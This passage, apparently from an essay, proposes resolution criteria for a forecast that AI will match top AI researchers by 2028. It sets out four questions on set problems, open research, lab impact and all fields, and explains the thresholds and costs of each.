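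The essay's reasons help fill the gaps. One is that AI already speeds up AI development. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on tasks with a clear goal and limits was twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These are signs of rapid change, but people working with AI can double their pace even if AI alone can't match the best of them.

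Patel's other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel accepts that AI has progressed more on problems with checkable answers, but argues that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories mostly want cheaper training or better models. A good rewrite of the forecast should test that argument, so it needs one question about solving assigned problems and another about choosing which problems to work on.

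In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, so office employment shouldn't decide whether the forecast came true.

The concept is that an AI system, working without human direction, does AI research as well as leading researchers do. The shared terms are:

- *Deadline.* November 13, 2028, two years after the essay, for questions 1 to 3. Patel should give a separate probability for January 13, 2027, to cover "a couple of months".
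- *System.* Any AI system that exists by the deadline, released or not, if outside testers can use it. A team of AI agents counts as one system. People may approve spending and stop unsafe work but may not suggest ideas or fix mistakes.
- *People.* Twenty researchers, each of whom has led work that at least two leading AI companies use in their models. They may use ordinary software and any AI released before the essay appeared, but nothing newer.
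- *Resources.* Each side gets the same computing power for experiments. Running the AI itself may cost no more than the researcher's pay for the same period, at a rate of $1 million a year.
- *Resolver.* Three researchers with no job, shares or contracts at an AI company. They don't know which work came from whom.
- *If nobody runs the test within a year of the deadline.* The resolvers may rely on a similar published study, or on an outside evaluator's report from inside a laboratory. If there is neither, the question resolves as "cannot be judged".

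| Question | Resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|
| 1. Set problems | Each researcher works for four weeks on a different new problem with a stated goal and a numerical score. The system works on the same 20 problems and does at least as well on eight or more |
| 2. Matches the best AI researchers | Each researcher gets eight weeks and a single instruction: find something that makes AI training cheaper or models more capable. The system does the same 20 times. The resolvers compare the results in random pairs and judge the system's work at least as useful in eight or more |
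| 3. Effect inside a laboratory | An outside evaluator with at least three months' access reports that randomly chosen projects without human researchers advanced at least as fast as projects with them |
| 4. Every field | By December 31, 2030, a system does at least as well as a leading expert in each of 20 fields that the resolvers draw at random, after that date, from a list published with the question |

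The threshold of eight out of 20 allows for bad luck. A system as good as the researchers would have an even chance in each comparison and would win at least eight about 87% of the time. A system with a one-in-five chance in each comparison would do so about 3% of the time. Matching the researchers one at a time is enough, because they are already among the best. Comparing the system with the best human result on every problem would be too demanding, because it would set the system against a composite of 20 people.

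Question 2 is the main question because "AI research" includes deciding what to study. If question 1 resolves "yes" and question 2 "no", Patel was right that AI would solve well-defined problems but wrong that this would be enough. If both resolve "no", the ability to solve well-defined problems came more slowly than expected. Question 2 looks harder on the evidence from November 2026. Hong found that models doing research reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

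Question 4 uses 20 fields to test whether the system beats experts in "every" field. A system that beats them in 90% of all fields would pass in all 20 only 12% of the time, while one that beats them in 99% would pass 82% of the time. The deadline follows the more generous meaning of "by 2030", but the resolvers should also publish the verdict for the end of 2029.

This test is much more expensive than the one for vision. Paying 20 researchers at that rate costs about $1.5 million for question 1 and $3.1 million for question 2, before computing costs. A forecaster can't pay for that, but a large AI company could run question 2 on projects it would fund anyway, and METR's stay at Anthropic shows that companies sometimes let outsiders in. If none does, the fallback alone decides the outcome, and "cannot be judged" is a real possibility. Patel could reduce that risk by naming, before the deadline,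 a cheaper result that would count as losing. Hong's test is one candidate. If no model meets the employee standard on most of the group's research tasks by November 2028, it would be hard to argue that AI has caught up with the best researchers in the world.
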